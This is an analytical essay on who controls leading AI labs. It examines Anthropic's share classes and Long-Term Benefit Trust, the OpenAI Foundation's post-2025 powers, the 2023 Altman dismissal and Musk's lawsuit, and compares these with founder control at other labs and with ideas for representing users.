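The best defence of PBC status is that it protects directors who want to do the right thing, though it can't make other directors do it. This protection matters most when somebody tries to buy the company.

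In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he would be a bad owner for a public forum. This is slightly too strong, since Delaware lets an ordinary company's board turn down a high offer if it honestly believes its own plans will eventually be worth more. But once such a board decides to sell the company for cash, it generally has to get the best price it can.

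Suppose one bidder offers $1.3 trillion for a lab and plans to end outside testing, while another offers $1.1 trillion and would keep it. An ordinary corporation's board that had decided to sell would have to take the higher offer, but the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could accept the lower one. Susan Mac Cormac (2024), a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, thinks that a PBC's board must in many cases refuse a higher bid if it believes the buyer would not maintain the public benefit.

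This protection is largely untested at the labs' size. The listed PBCs that ABC News names, such as the glasses company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. When a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025, a nonprofit still controlled the company, so the refusal did not test PBC law. At Anthropic, the founders' votes are a stronger defence against an unwanted bid than its PBC status, which would mainly help the directors if shareholders sued them for refusing.

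A buyer can also get much of what it wants from a lab by hiring its staff instead of bidding for the company. In 2024, Microsoft hired away most of the staff of Inflection AI, which, according to aspadari, was also a public benefit corporation. The board's power to refuse a sale did not allow it to stop employees from taking other jobs.

The freedom to put the public ahead of profit also makes directors more powerful. Suppose a lab's directors sincerely believed that humanity's future depended on one candidate winning an election, and had their chatbot favour that candidate. This might break other laws, but if shareholders complained that it had driven customers away, the directors could reply that they were serving the company's public benefit. An ordinary corporation's board would have to explain how favouring the candidate was good for business.

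## Who can overrule the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI?

The directors of a public benefit corporation have a lot of freedom to decide what serves the public, so it matters who can choose and dismiss them. At Anthropic, a trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders control the election of the other three. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints all the directors.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

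In its November 2026 listing, Anthropic offered the public 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Those shares all belong to a single class, one of five in its October registration statement.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Does it share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
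| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most shareholder matters, including who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't. The founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1% of that vote however much new stock Anthropic sells. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a founder could give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

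*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, in non-voting shares. These would generally become voting shares if sold to an unrelated buyer. The buyer would then share the 49.9% of votes with everyone else, and the founders' share of the vote would not change.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats, four of them currently filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair.

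When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors. They own no shares in the company. Weinberg reported in The Information that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. They serve one-year terms, which their colleagues can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote.

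Anthropic's founders, however, helped choose the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees must also tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Advance notice gives management a chance to object, but no veto.

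*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as able to block important company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the October filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. A trustee who dislikes a decision can advise the directors, and the trust can ultimately replace the four directors it elects.

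### A 4–3 vote on the board

Suppose Anthropic's management wants to let a new model run most of the company's AI research without human approval. The trust's four directors think this is too dangerous and the founders' three directors disagree, so the board votes 4–3 against the plan.

The founders can't reverse this at a shareholder meeting. They would win the vote, but Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, and shareholders can't normally give the board orders. The founders can't dismiss the four directors either, because that power generally belongs to the trust. If they replaced their own three directors, they would still lose 4–3. If Dario Amodei went ahead anyway, the four directors could dismiss him as chief executive.

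On paper, the trust can overrule the founders, but its majority is narrow. Zinner reports that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If the trust couldn't get that approval for its preferred candidate, it might have only three directors it fully trusted.

An empty seat would be worse, and one of the trust's four seats was vacant in October, just before the listing, because the director Jay Kreps had resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), found that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. With that seat empty, the vote in the example would be 3–3, and Amodei would decide whether to approve his own management's plan. If the new charter has the same rule, the trust can lose control of the board just by being slow to fill a vacancy.

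The question might also never reach the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust elected both directors, and they could ask for a vote. But they would first need to know management's plans, and the people best placed to tell them work for Amodei.

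### A shareholder vote, with and without the founders

Suppose a pension fund asks Anthropic to publish all its political donations, and 70% of the Class A votes are in favour. If every shareholder votes, the result depends entirely on whether the founders agree with each other.

| The founders | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| United against the proposal | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Deadlocked | 70% | 30% |

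In the first case, the fund gets 70% of 49.9%, which is 34.9%. It would lose even if every Class A shareholder voted with it.

In the second case, three founders want to publish, three don't, and one can't decide. Lichtenberg explains that if the founders can't reach a majority, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The fund then wins easily, although such proposals are usually only advice to the board.

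The founders hold part of the 49.9%. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing, for a total of roughly 1.7 billion. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Four of the seven founders can direct the special share, so the Amodei siblings need to persuade only two of the other five. The share lapses if the number of founders still at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them could presumably cast 50.1% of the company's vote.

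After the share lapses, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so only about a third face election each year. KSL notes that companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Unlike the founders' power, which ends when enough of them leave, the trust's power does not expire.

### Can anyone overrule the trust?

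Published accounts give different answers, partly because they describe different versions of the rules.

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic introduced a trust that would be able to elect more of the company's directors over time. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would rise over the years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized this arrangement, arguing that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

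According to loops, by early October 2026 Anthropic's charter had no provision that let shareholders override the trust without its consent. Loops guessed that the trust agreement, which was still secret, allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. Anthropic then published that agreement and the founders' agreement with its October filing.

Mowshowitz, who went through the filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is the best available answer because it concerns the rules for the listed company and fits the share structure. If the founders' 50.1% were enough, they wouldn't need the employees. His reading also explains why Anthropic would give its staff a class of stock that has no value and votes on only a few matters. But Stokel-Walker says that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from a variety of parties,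 so others may also have to consent, and the exact majority required is best treated as unsettled.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's survival depends on Anthropic's staff. They could protect it by refusing to side with the founders. But they know the founders personally, and most of them probably joined because they trusted the founders. They also own ordinary shares, so they have money at stake. Rijo reports that employees who join a rival lose their voting stock, which removes some of the voters most likely to disagree with management.

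### OpenAI's Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received slightly more. The other owners could together outvote the Foundation in an ordinary shareholder election, so its control depends on a separate right to appoint and remove every director of the company.

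It got that right in writing because OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and those of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have gone to court to stop the reorganisation. They let it proceed on conditions, including these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' returns against it.
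- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

The first condition is much stricter than Delaware's ordinary balancing duty. It would still be hard to enforce, because directors could use Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals to justify a quick release. The committee's power to halt a release is more useful because it is specific and people can see whether the committee uses it.

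Before OpenAI releases a model, an internal group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. If they approve it, the release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. The committee's members therefore need enough time and good information, but they get most of their information from the company they are checking.

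### The same people on both boards

Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman was one of them at the time of the reorganisation. Suppose that seven of the Foundation's nine directors serve on both boards, and the company's board approves a dangerous release. The Foundation can dismiss that board, but seven of the nine people voting on the dismissal would be judging their own decision.

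The Foundation also depends financially on the company. At OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion in October 2025, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. A safety decision that reduced the company's value by a tenth would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion. This gives its directors the kind of financial interest that Anthropic's trustees were supposed to avoid. OpenAI presents the stake as a strength, since the Foundation will have more to give away if the company does well.

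About a year after the reorganisation, Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the mission better than earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she said that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said it was very hard to know how well OpenAI is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much. Outsiders can't tell whether the safety committee has never halted a release because it didn't need to or because it was afraid to.

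OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control, and it has slightly separated the Foundation's board from the company's. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Delaware had wanted at least two Foundation directors from outside the company's board within a year, and Christiano's appointment seems to have met that deadline with about a month to spare. The two directors can raise concerns, but they can't outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

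### A board dismisses Altman and loses

OpenAI's nonprofit has used its power over the chief executive once. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned that evening.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, its legal position was as strong as a board's can be. The nonprofit controlled the business, and investors had no votes to remove its directors. A later independent review concluded that the directors had acted within their authority and that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had caused the dismissal.

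OpenAI's directors told Microsoft that they were dismissing Sam Altman only shortly before they told the public, and they never gave the staff a detailed explanation. They appointed one interim chief executive on Friday and another on Sunday. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, also signed it. The other three could legally have refused to reinstate Altman, but the company would soon have had almost no employees. Altman returned as chief executive four days after his dismissal.

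If the board had prepared a successor and shown people its evidence, it might have kept a few hundred employees. But it would still have depended on the staff being willing to work for someone else.

Anthropic's trust would face much the same problem. If its four directors dismissed Dario Amodei, they would still have to deal with his sister, who is the company's president, and the other five founders, who have worked with him for years. Anthropic's employees also appear to have a legal way to help the founders overrule the trust, and might only have to vote. OpenAI's employees had no such option and had to threaten to destroy the company to get Altman back.

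There is a decent case for letting staff overrule the board. If almost everyone who understands the technology thinks a few part-time directors have made a terrible mistake, the directors may well be wrong. But the board has its power for cases where the directors are right and the staff are too committed or too well paid to see it.

### Why Musk lost

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission in court. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million, and left its board in 2018. He later sued, claiming that its leaders had taken money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for themselves. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had sued too late.

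Musk had to file his main claim within three years of when he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. He filed in August 2024, so he was too late if that was before August 2021. By then OpenAI had operated a for-profit business for more than two years, with $1 billion from Microsoft. In September 2020 Musk had posted on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He argued that he only understood what was happening later, but the jury understandably didn't accept this.

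Musk can't win this case because he filed his claim too late, but the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI kept its promises. Courts have good reason to enforce such deadlines, because witnesses forget and other people make plans assuming that nobody will object. By 2024, investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and thousands of people had taken jobs there.

Musk also had a conflict of interest in defending the mission, since he owned a competing lab that would have benefited if OpenAI had lost. But hardly anyone else could have brought the case, apart from the attorneys general, who chose to negotiate. As a result, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission by converting from a charity into a huge business.

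### The Ben & Jerry's objection

While the worry so far has been that people who are supposed to protect a mission are too weak, Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, objects to giving power to mission directors who answer to nobody. His example is Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board, which mostly chose its own members, would look after the ice cream maker's social mission. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states responded by selling their Unilever investments. Unilever's shareholders were paying for a political decision by people they had not chosen and could not remove.

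Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, and their mission is far vaguer. If they came to believe that humanity needed Anthropic to shut down, or to support a particular government, they could elect directors who agreed. A mistake by the people in charge of a leading AI lab could also do a lot more harm than one by the people in charge of an ice cream company.

The usual reply to Fried's objection is that directors whom shareholders can dismiss will end up serving shareholders, so that kind of accountability would defeat the purpose. Anthropic's trust also has less freedom than the objection suggests, because it elects only four of the seven directors and can't manage the company itself. And Ben & Jerry's independent board failed to stop Unilever from selling the brand's Israeli business in 2022 to a local manufacturer, who kept selling the ice cream in the disputed areas. The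 board sued, but a judge refused to block the arrangement.

Fried is right, though, that someone should be able to remove a trustee who is corrupt or plainly unfit, and the other trustees may be too close to that trustee to do it. Besides shareholders, a court or a public official could have this power, as the attorneys general already do to some extent at OpenAI.

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other big American labs belong to companies in which founders can outvote everybody else.

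| Lab | Who decides who sits on the board? | Is there a separate body to protect a mission? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold just over half of Alphabet's votes | No |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half of the votes | No |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes | No |
| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | Yes, the trust |
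| OpenAI | The Foundation | Yes, the Foundation |

Weinberg notes that Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta while owning less than 15% of its shares. If every other shareholder thought Meta's AI was dangerous and voted for new directors, Zuckerberg could still re-elect the old ones. SpaceX gave Musk his extra votes before its stock market listing in June 2026. Page and Brin at least have to agree with each other or persuade some other shareholders.

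Anthropic's founders have about as much control over ordinary votes as Zuckerberg has, but someone else chooses four of Anthropic's directors, a constraint Zuckerberg doesn't face. At the three rivals, shareholders can sue or sell and regulators can intervene, but no one inside the company can overrule the person in charge. The structures at Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore better than their rivals', even if they work only some of the time. It is unclear how much better they are, since Lévesque found that labs with quite different structures behaved alike.

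### Who represents the users?

No lab lets its users elect a director. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to consider the public, but they choose each other, and so far have chosen distinguished Americans. OpenAI's Foundation has a duty to humanity, but no one outside it elects its directors. When Anthropic decided which companies could use Mythos, the banks and hospitals it left out had no representative in the decision.

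People can buy Class A shares, or own them through a pension fund, but the founders can outvote them. The public may also get some money through Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into the fund, about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. These are Class N shares, so the fund can't vote on anything important.

Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, propose that the law require AI startups to have a safety committee on their board. Anthropic and OpenAI already have such committees, so the requirement would mostly affect newer companies. It would also stop a lab from quietly abolishing its committee, but whoever controlled the board would still choose the members.

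A law could go further and reserve board seats for people who own no shares. Germany does this for workers, who elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 employees. But employees are easy to identify and care a lot about how the company treats them. A lab has hundreds of millions of users, some with several accounts, and most would ignore a board election. The lab could also influence the vote, because many users would ask its chatbot how to vote.

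From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to obey the result if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing these votes, and almost nine in ten were against. But Facebook had around a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if about 300 million had voted. Facebook went ahead with the changes.

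A small random group might work better than a mass election. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. The participants took the task seriously, and their rules overlapped only partly with Anthropic's. But they had no power to make the company use their rules. A similar panel could be given a binding vote, for example on whether a lab may show political content or sell analysis of its users' chats.

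For now, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's promises, are the closest thing to public representatives at any of these companies. Both won statewide elections, and voters can remove them. But they have other priorities. California's attorney general wanted OpenAI to stay in the state and got a commitment that it would, which gives him a reason not to push the company too hard. They also answer only to voters in their own states, so a ChatGPT user in Texas or India has no say in who they are.
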